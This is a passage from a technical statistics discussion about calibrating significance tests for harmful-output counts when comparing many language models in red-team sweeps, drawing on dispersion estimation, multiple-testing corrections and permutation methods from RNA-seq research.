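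A thousand null experiments are enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent, since the standard error at 5 per cent is about 0.7 percentage points. They are too few to check the accuracy of p-values near one in a million. *Package {depower}*, the manual for an R package that calculates power, recommends at least 5,000 simulations and far more than the reciprocal of the significance level. At a level of one in a million, that means well over a million simulations.

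### Power

Maximum likelihood had the lowest power in Svensson's simulations. The method of moments and the transformer had similar power, with the transformer marginally higher at three observations per group and the method of moments higher at nine.

Maximum likelihood's low power may partly result from its conservative p-values, because a test that rejects too rarely when there is no difference will usually also miss more real differences. A fairer comparison would first adjust each method's cut-off to give the same false-positive rate. The result for moment estimates is more convincing with nine observations per group, where the methods should differ less in calibration.

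The power results also count against the explanation that S² was taken across both groups. With three observations per group, a true δ of 1 and φ = 0.135, a test that takes S² across both groups would detect the difference about half the time, because the real difference inflates the variance. A test that takes S² within groups would detect it about 90 per cent of the time. *NB-Transformer* gives a power of 85 per cent for this group size and δ, presumably for the transformer, and Svensson found that the moment-based test had about the same power. The power therefore seems to fit S² taken within groups, although the moment-based p-values seem to fit S² taken across both. In either case, the earlier advice to take S² within each model and use a t cut-off for small samples still holds.

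### What the speed is worth

The speed advantage of moment estimates is about 1,000-fold in the study but 54-fold in the Hugging Face figures. This is probably because Svensson's published timings are for many problems processed at once as arrays, while the *NB-Transformer Accuracy Validation Script* sends problems to the moment function one at a time. If so, much of the 0.021 milliseconds is probably the overhead of calling the function.

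The table uses the slower Hugging Face timings to estimate the total computing time on a single processor.

| Job | Comparisons | Maximum likelihood | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair in PandaGuard | 268,000 | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| The 100-model sweep | 4.95 million | 93 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| Svensson's genetic screen | 400 million | 5.2 days | 2.3 hours |
| The 100-model sweep, resampled 1,000 times | 4.95 billion | 65 days | 29 hours |

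Fits to 159 prompts take longer than fits to six counts, so actual running times would be somewhat longer, but the comparisons are easy to split between processors. Moment estimates save at most a few hours of cheap computing on one pass through a large sweep.

That is little compared with the time needed to generate the data. Suppose each model gets only ten prompts, with ten completions each, for every combination of harm category and attack. The sweep then needs 10 million completions. At 300 tokens each and an assumed 10,000 tokens per second, generating them takes about three and a half days, not counting the time a judge needs to label them. Fitting every comparison by maximum likelihood would add less than 2 per cent to the generation time. With 159 prompts and 100 completions each, generation at the same speed would take about a year and a half.

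Speed matters more when an analyst repeats the whole analysis, for example by resampling the prompts 1,000 times to check the standard errors. The analyst can save time by calculating each model's means and variances once and reusing them. The 100-model sweep has only 100,000 combinations of model, harm category and attack, and each one appears in 99 comparisons. A paired test also needs a covariance for each pair of models, but one matrix multiplication gives all of them for a given category and attack. *Source code for crispyx.glm*, from a program for genetic screens, similarly calculates the control group's statistics once and stores them for later comparisons. It also estimates the dispersion by moments by default.

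Reliability may matter more than speed in an automated sweep. Maximum likelihood failed on 1.3 per cent of the simulated problems. The true failure rate may be higher, because the script counts every fit that finishes without an error as a success and suppresses statsmodels' convergence warnings. At 1.3 per cent, about 64,000 of the 4.95 million comparisons would end without a p-value, and someone would have to decide how to handle them. The moment calculation always finishes if both models have produced at least one harmful output.

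## Moment estimates across thousands or millions of comparisons

Estimates of φ can be accurate on average but badly wrong in the comparisons that matter most. An analyst who runs millions of tests reports only the most extreme results, and estimates of φ that are too low produce extreme results far more often than accurate ones do. Average errors like those Svensson measured therefore give little idea of how reliable the most significant differences in a sweep are.

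### Extreme z values and low estimates of φ

The 100-model sweep has 4.95 million comparisons. The analyst can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, to keep the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent or less. A difference then counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 1 in 100 million, which raises the cut-off for z from 1.96 to 5.73.

If φ̂ is half the true φ and the mean count is large enough to ignore the 1/μ term, the standard error is too small by a factor of √2. A reported z of 5.73 is then really 4.05, which has a p-value of about 5 in 100,000, some 5,000 times larger than the reported one. The p-value changes much less at the usual cut-off, where a reported z of 1.96 is really 1.39 and the p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.17.

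To see how this affects a whole sweep, suppose that no two models differ, and that the estimated variance of δ is half the true value in 10 per cent of comparisons, correct in 80 per cent, and one and a half times the true value in the other 10 per cent.

| Estimated variance | Comparisons | False positives at z = 1.96 | False positives at z = 5.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 495,000 | 82,000 | 25 |
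| Correct | 3.96 million | 198,000 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 times the true value | 495,000 | 8,000 | under 0.001 |

Comparisons with a low variance estimate produce 28 per cent of the false positives at the 5 per cent level and almost all of them at the Bonferroni cut-off, where the sweep has about 25 false positives instead of the intended 0.05. Overestimates elsewhere can't make up for this, because they can remove at most the 0.04 false positives expected from the other comparisons.

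How often the estimated variance is that far off depends mainly on the number of prompts. The next table uses the values for text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B (μ = 5.36, φ = 1.10), with moment estimates and separate prompts for each model. The false-positive rates come from the t distribution, as if the errors in the estimated variance came from normal data with the same precision. Real counts are skewed, so the rates are only rough.

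| Prompts per model | Typical error in the variance | False-positive rate at z = 1.96 | False positives in 4.95 million at z = 5.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 40% | 7% | about 400 |
| 50 | 20% | 5.6% | about 3 |
| 159 | 12% | 5.2% | about 0.3 |
| No limit | 0% | 5% | 0.05 |

Estimation error in φ is a minor problem with 159 prompts, even at the Bonferroni cut-off, which corresponds to a confidence level of 99.999999 per cent. But dividing 159 prompts among 12 harm categories leaves about 13 in each, and with so few, a test that looks almost calibrated at the 5 per cent level gives thousands of times too many false positives in the far tail. Ordinary simulations would not reveal this because they stop at much lower confidence levels. Those by Bowyer and colleagues, for example, covered levels from 80 to 99.5 per cent.

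Some software does not analyse such small groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a package for AI evaluations that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Bonferroni correction and false discovery rates

The Bonferroni correction is valid whatever the dependence between tests, but it greatly reduces power. With 159 separate prompts per model and a standard error of 0.127 for the log rate ratio, B's measured rate must be at least 2.07 times A's to reach a z of 5.73. Giving both models the same prompts increases power, but it can still be low after the correction. If the true ratio is 1.3 and the models' per-prompt rates have a correlation of 0.9, a paired test has 99 per cent power at the 5 per cent level but only about 9 per cent after the correction.

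Many analysts therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences they report. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m,

and report the k comparisons with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are accurate, q is the highest share of false positives to expect.

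The cut-off rises with the number of differences the procedure reports. If it reports 500,000 differences with q = 0.05, the cut-off is 500,000 × 0.05/4,950,000, or about 0.005, which corresponds to a z of 2.80. Underestimating the variance by half at that cut-off makes the reported p-value about nine times too small, compared with 5,000 times at the Bonferroni cut-off. If the procedure reports only ten differences, the cut-off is about 1 in 10 million, and the procedure is nearly as sensitive to bad estimates of φ as the Bonferroni correction.

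Large sweeps probably resemble the case with many real differences, because models vary so much in how well their developers have trained them to refuse. But the ten most significant results out of the 500,000 still come from the far tail, where low estimates of φ are concentrated.

### One model in 99 comparisons

For each harm category and attack, every model appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs. If model A has an unlucky set of completions, it looks worse than it should in all 99. When all the models have the same variance, the estimates of δ for two pairs that share a model have a correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5.

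A bad variance estimate for model A also affects every comparison that includes A. The variance of δ is the sum of one term from each model. If the two terms should be equal, but A's is half its correct value and the other is correct, the total is a quarter too small. A reported z of 5.73 should then be 4.96, and the reported p-value is 70 times too small. This is a much smaller error than the factor of 5,000.

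Because of this dependence, most sweeps have fewer false positives than average and a few have many more, though the expected number is unchanged. In those few sweeps, nearly all the false positives involve the same one or two models. An analyst who finds that one model differs significantly from 40 others therefore has far fewer than 40 independent pieces of evidence. Reusing the same requests under all 20 attack types adds more dependence, because a request that suits A under one attack will tend to suit it under several others.

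The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but pairs of models that share a member don't clearly qualify. A stricter version holds under any dependence and divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 16 for 4.95 million tests. Even then, the guarantee limits only the average share of false positives over many sweeps, and the share in one sweep can be much higher.

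The structure that causes this problem also makes it easier to deal with, because an unpaired sweep needs only one dispersion for each of the 100,000 combinations of model, category and attack. Even maximum likelihood would take about two minutes to estimate them all. A red team can also check the estimates for suspicious values, for example by listing every model whose φ̂ is far below that of the other models on the same prompts.

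### Borrowing information from other estimates

Geneticists have dealt with the same difficulty for years. RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) counts the RNA molecules that each gene produces in a tissue sample, and researchers test thousands of genes for a difference between two conditions, often with two or three samples per condition. With so few samples, a separate estimate of φ for each gene is nearly useless. León-Novelo and colleagues simulated sets of three counts with a mean of 100 and a true φ of 1.2, and half of the maximum-likelihood estimates were below 0.65.

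The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a value typical of similar genes. The most widely used program is DESeq2, which Love, Huber and Anders (2014) introduced in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*. *Inferential considerations for low-count RNA-seq transcripts* describes its three steps. DESeq2 first estimates φ for each gene by an adjusted form of maximum likelihood, then fits a curve relating φ to the mean count. Finally, it combines the two by using the curve as the centre of a prior distribution. *An evaluation of RNA-seq differential analysis methods* gives this prior as log-normal.

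A simplified version of the last step is

ln φ(shrunk) = w ln φ̂ + (1 − w) ln φ(trend), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error of ln φ̂ and τ is the standard deviation of the true values of ln φ around the trend. Imprecise estimates get a small w and move a long way.

Suppose a model's φ̂ is 0.55, the trend value is 1.10, and τ is 1, about the spread among the five fitted values from Feng and colleagues. With 13 prompts, s is about 0.66 and shrinkage raises the estimate to 0.68. With 159 prompts, s is about 0.19 and the estimate rises only to 0.56. Shrinkage would therefore barely change the estimates for a red team with a full prompt set, unless the true dispersions were much closer together than those five fitted values.

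Shrinkage can start from moment estimates instead of maximum likelihood estimates. *DREAMSeq* (2018) shrinks a moment estimate for each gene, and an earlier genomics package, sSeq, also shrinks moment estimates. edgeR, the main alternative to DESeq2, estimates each gene's dispersion by a related method and, according to *Tool choice matters* (2026), uses F-tests where DESeq2 uses Wald tests.

In *Dispersion Estimation and Its Effect on Test Performance in RNA-seq Data Analysis*, Landau and Liu (2013) compared several methods on simulated data. The methods that shrank dispersion estimates moderately gave the best tests.

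Shrinkage has a drawback for red teams that geneticists with only three samples have to accept. With the unaltered moment estimate, the Wald test depends only on the sample variances, so it stays valid when the counts are not negative binomial. With a shrunken φ̂, the test no longer depends only on those variances. For example, if three prompts in a hundred nearly always succeed against a model, its φ of about 18 is real, and pulling it towards a trend value of 1.10 makes the test overconfident. An analyst who shrinks should leave estimates far above the trend unchanged.

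### False positives in large genetic data sets

Larger samples did not solve the problem in genetics. *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) applied DESeq2 and edgeR to 13 data sets of 100 to 1,376 samples. One data set had 51 tumour samples taken before immunotherapy and 58 taken during it. DESeq2 found 144 genes that differed between the two groups and edgeR found 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists.

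Li and colleagues then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. Shuffling removes any real difference between the groups, yet DESeq2 reported more genes in the shuffled data than in the original data in 85 per cent of the shuffles, and edgeR did so in 79 per cent. Of the 319 genes that edgeR had reported in the original data, it also reported 194 in at least half of the shuffled data sets. Genes with the largest apparent differences in the original data were the most likely to be false positives.

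The negative binomial distribution fitted these genes worse than others, and every gene that appeared in at least a tenth of the shuffled data sets had outliers. These outliers resemble a few prompts that nearly always succeed. A likelihood-based estimate of φ gives such counts too little weight, so the group that receives more of them in a shuffle looks significantly different.

Researchers disagree about what causes the excess false positives. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, found that capping the largest counts removed much of the excess. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*, replied with simulated data that followed the negative binomial distribution exactly and had no outliers, with 376 samples in one group and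 386 in the other. Both programs still exceeded their target false discovery rates. Ge and colleagues suspect errors in the dispersion estimates. Random error in φ̂ should be small with so many samples, so a systematic bias, perhaps from the shrinkage, seems more likely.

Capping extreme counts would be a poor choice for red teams because it would understate the model's mean harmful-output rate. A prompt that succeeds 99 times in 100 is a real finding, whereas an extreme count in a gene may be a laboratory error.

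Li and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the counts. *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* (2024) raises the same concern about DESeq2 and edgeR but reports that the Wilcoxon test did no better than the other methods on the same data. Ge and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. In their simulations with real differences, rescaling each sample by its total count had distorted the unchanged genes, and they had rescaled the data for every method except the Wilcoxon test. Their main result does not depend on those simulations, because shuffling all the genes leaves no real differences to cause this distortion.

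This part of the dispute has little bearing on red teaming, where every prompt normally gets the same number of completions and nothing needs rescaling. The Wilcoxon test has a different drawback there, which is that it can report a difference between models with the same average rate of harmful output. Suppose model A has a harmful-output rate of 1 per cent on 97 prompts and 99 per cent on three, while model B has a rate of 3.94 per cent on all 100. The means are equal, but B has the higher rate on 97 prompts, so the Wilcoxon test would almost always report a difference. Li and colleagues don't regard this as a serious fault, since a change in spread may also interest a biologist, but it is a serious fault for a red team that wants to compare average harm.

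In *The permuted score test for robust differential expression analysis*, Barry, Niu and colleagues (2025) used data from a CRISPR screen, in which researchers switch genes off or on and measure the effects. They shuffled each gene's counts, tested about 27,000 genes using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 0.1, and repeated this 1,000 times. Shuffling removes real differences, so a calibrated method should report any genes at all in at most one data set in ten. MASS, an R package that fits each gene separately by maximum likelihood, reported 1,138 genes on average, and DESeq2 reported 83.

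The gap between MASS and DESeq2 suggests that shrinkage helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem, although the two programs also differ in other ways. In simulations where the negative binomial model was correct, MASS had a false discovery rate above 35 per cent with 100 samples in total, but met the 10 per cent target with 1,000. Barry and colleagues attribute the excess false discoveries to inaccurate dispersion estimates. Many prompt sets have close to 100 prompts, so this is one of the more worrying results for red teams that use maximum likelihood.

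Ai and Niu (2026) found smaller errors in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*. They used real single-cell data to test pairs of a genetic change and a gene whose activity it might alter, 50 with a known effect and 950 without one. An ordinary negative binomial score test had a false discovery rate of 6.56 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent, and detected 78 per cent of the known effects.

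### How far the genetic evidence applies

Red teams have several advantages over most geneticists. They often have more than a hundred prompts per model, so random error in φ̂ is modest. They can also send the same prompts to every model, which removes part of the variation between prompts from each comparison.

Harmful-output counts also cannot exceed the number of completions per prompt. With 100 completions per prompt and a mean of 5.36, their variance cannot exceed 5.36 × 94.64, or 507, so φ cannot exceed about 17.5. By contrast, León-Novelo and colleagues give an example from a diabetes study in which counts of one group of gut bacteria in ten children ranged from 118 to 60,886. A single prompt can still have a large but limited effect on the variance, and averages over prompts become approximately normal sooner than averages over genes would.

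However, DESeq2 and edgeR failed on the data sets that Li and colleagues used, which had at least 50 samples per condition. A test that relies on the negative binomial shape can therefore fail even with a prompt set of ordinary size. A Wald test with separate moment estimates doesn't rely on that shape, so these failures are not direct evidence against it, but they do show that a method can pass many simulations and still go wrong on real counts.

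### Swapping model labels within prompts

A permutation test replaces the normal distribution with one made from the data. Barry and colleagues fit a negative binomial model once, without the treatment, and compute the score statistic z. They then shuffle the treatment labels B times and recompute the statistic each time. The two-sided p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled |z| at least as large as the observed |z|)/(B + 1).

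When the model includes only two groups of equal size, the value of φ̂ doesn't affect the result of this test. The denominator of the score statistic depends on the data only through the shared mean and φ̂, and shuffling changes neither. If φ̂ is half what it should be, the observed z and all the shuffled ones increase by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With other variables in the model, this holds only approximately, but in an example with a true φ of 1, Barry and colleagues varied the assumed value from 0.1 to 10 and found that the actual and shuffled statistics kept nearly the same spread.

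By contrast, *SCEPTRE improves calibration and sensitivity in single-cell CRISPR screen analysis* (2021) reports that ordinary negative binomial regression with φ fixed at 1 was miscalibrated when the true φ was 0.2 or 5, and also when a quarter of the counts were replaced by zeros. A resampling test built on the same regression stayed calibrated.

A permutation version of DESeq2 made no false discoveries in any of the 1,000 repeats on the shuffled CRISPR data. On the original data it reported about 3,500 genes, compared with 4,000 for ordinary DESeq2 and 8,000 for MASS. In Ai and Niu's single-cell data, two permutation tests had false discovery rates of 4.97 and 4.56 per cent. They detected 74 and 72 per cent of the known effects, slightly fewer than the ordinary test did.

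When both models received the same prompts, the natural shuffle swaps A's and B's counts on each prompt with probability one half. A swap changes the sign of the difference on that prompt and keeps the pairing. Shuffling counts between prompts would lose the pairing and much of the test's power. If swapping the models on any prompt would leave the distribution of the counts unchanged, the swap test is valid for any number of prompts and any distribution of rates.

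That condition is stronger than equal mean rates. A model with a few very vulnerable prompts and a model with a low rate on every prompt can have the same mean, but the differences between them are skewed, while random sign changes always produce a symmetric distribution. Ai and Niu found that two sign-flipping tests in their single-cell analysis had false discovery rates of about 59 per cent, because each genetic change was present in only a few cells, which made the statistics highly skewed. Red teams have equal numbers of counts from the two models, so they should see much less skew, but a comparison that depends on a handful of prompts carries the same risk.

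Computing a separate standard error for each shuffled difference does not fix this. One of the two sign-flipping tests did so for every flip and performed no better than the other. Separate standard errors are more useful when the models received different prompts and the analyst shuffles labels across all the counts. In large samples, they make the shuffling test a valid test of equal means even when the two distributions have different shapes. In a simulation where φ varied with another variable, Ai and Niu's label-shuffling test with such standard errors rejected close to 5 per cent of the time, while an ordinary score test and a permutation test with model-based standard errors rejected too often.

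Permutation can also recover power when a normal cut-off is too strict. Ai and Niu tested for the effects of rare mutations in 474 cancer cell lines. For the rarest mutations, a test with a normal cut-off rejected 1.3 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, against 4.9 per cent for permutation. For one mutation present in fewer than 1 per cent of the lines, the test had 42 per cent power at the largest effect with the normal cut-off and 72 per cent with permutation. Comparisons between well-defended models, where only a few prompts produce harmful output, may behave similarly.

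Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the number of prompts limits how small a p-value can be. If A and B have different counts on k prompts, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of signs, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ. Reaching the Bonferroni cut-off therefore takes at least 28 such prompts, with all the differences in the same direction. With 13 prompts the smallest possible p-value is 0.00024, so a z of 5.73 from so few prompts gives a p-value of about 1 in 100 million only under the normal approximation.

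Computing time is the other limit. Resolving a p-value of 1 in 100 million takes about 100 million shuffles, and doing that for all 4.95 million comparisons at a millionth of a second per shuffle would take about 16 years on one processor. Most comparisons need far fewer, because a few dozen shuffles are enough to show that a difference is unremarkable. Ai and Niu used a rule that stops early in such cases and never draws more than 25,000 shuffles per pair. With early stopping and faster algorithms, Barry and colleagues reduced the time by a factor of about 45,000, to 50 seconds for the whole CRISPR data set, compared with 14 seconds for ordinary DESeq2 and 345 seconds for MASS.

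Moment estimates suit resampling methods because each repetition takes little computation. Barry and colleagues mention Memento, a program for single-cell data that bootstraps a moment estimator by recomputing the estimate on many random resamples of the data.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model treats the per-prompt rates, the differences between models and perhaps the dispersions as draws from shared distributions, which it estimates from the whole sweep. This moves extreme estimates towards the centre. If the true values of δ have a standard deviation of 0.2 around zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.127, the model multiplies every estimate by 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.127²), or 0.71. The estimate of 0.140 for models A and B becomes 0.10. This reduces the exaggeration in the largest estimated differences, which the Bonferroni correction does not do.

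HiBayES, by Luettgau and colleagues, applies such models to AI evaluations. Llewellyn and colleagues say it requires the analyst to specify in advance which test items belong together. Their own method groups prompts by meaning and treats the number of groups as unknown.

Their model shares little information between groups, although it is called hierarchical. It gives each group's success rate the same uniform prior and does not estimate how much the rates vary between groups. It also reports uncertainty about the average over the groups in the data, not over prompts in general. The resulting intervals can be very narrow. On one set of attacks, the ordinary 95 per cent interval for the success rate on Pythia 2.8B ran from 0.13 to 0.28, while both ends of the grouped model's interval rounded to 0.24.

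That is odd for a method meant to correct an overstated sample size. A sweep that compared models using these intervals would treat the groups of prompts as a fixed list, and would report far too many differences if readers applied the results beyond those groups. A hierarchical model avoids this problem if it estimates the variation between groups and includes it in the uncertainty about new prompts.

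Such models require more assumptions than any other remedy, because the analyst has to choose a distribution for every level. If the chosen distribution of rates is smooth, a small cluster of prompts that nearly always succeed will look like noise. These models are also slow to fit. If a model covering all 100 language models took ten minutes to fit for one category and attack, fitting all 1,000 combinations of category and attack would take about a week on one processor. Such models are most useful when each category has few prompts, because separate estimates are then least reliable and benefit most from shared information.

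### Comparing a model with itself

None of these remedies shows whether the test is calibrated on the data at hand, but a red team can check by running the test on groups it knows do not differ. *Benchmarking integration of single-cell differential expression* did this with healthy lung cells from seven patients. It randomly divided each patient's cells into two groups, compared the groups and counted the genes with p-values below 0.05. Several methods based on edgeR found too many such genes.

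For a language model, the result of this check depends on whether the red team divides the completions or the prompts. If it puts 50 completions to each prompt in one group and the other 50 in the other, both groups have the same prompts and the same rates. The differences between prompts then cancel, so a Poisson test will pass, even though its false-positive rate is about 45 per cent when two models receive separate random prompts. An unpaired negative binomial test will give almost no false positives on the same split. Dividing the prompts into random halves, 79 in one and 80 in the other, reveals the Poisson test's fault, but it also makes a good test look slightly worse than it is, because each half has fewer prompts than the real comparisons.

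Neither division suits a paired test of two different models, because their weaknesses only partly overlap. The red team can instead randomly choose, for each prompt, whether to swap the two models' real counts, then run the paired test on the result. The swapped data keep the ceiling, the skew and the vulnerable prompts of the real data, but both labels have the same expected rate.

A few thousand such comparisons are enough to check a test at the 5 per cent level but not at very small p-values. *Robust differential expression testing for single-cell CRISPR screens* (2024) describes a suitable routine. Before looking at any results, the analyst runs as many comparisons with no real effect as there are real ones, and filters both in the same way. With 4.95 million swapped comparisons, a calibrated test should give about 495 p-values below 1 in 10,000 and about five below 1 in a million. A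 paired test on 13 prompts with a normal cut-off would give more than 10,000 p-values below 1 in 10,000, even if the per-prompt differences followed a normal distribution. Because each model appears in many pairs, the counts will vary more than they would if the tests were independent, so the red team should repeat the swaps several times and look for large departures from the expected counts.

A red team that uses this check to choose between methods should not run its tests on the same data. Ge and colleagues make this objection to Yang and colleagues' proposal to set the cap on outliers by trying several values on shuffled data. The team can avoid the problem by choosing the method on some harm categories and applying it to the others.

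Moment estimates especially need checks of this kind. Svensson tested them only on simulated counts, and the genetic studies of false positives tested mostly likelihood-based programs, so neither shows how a moment-based test behaves on the harmful-output counts of a real sweep. Running the tests on swapped data takes only about as long as running them on the real data.
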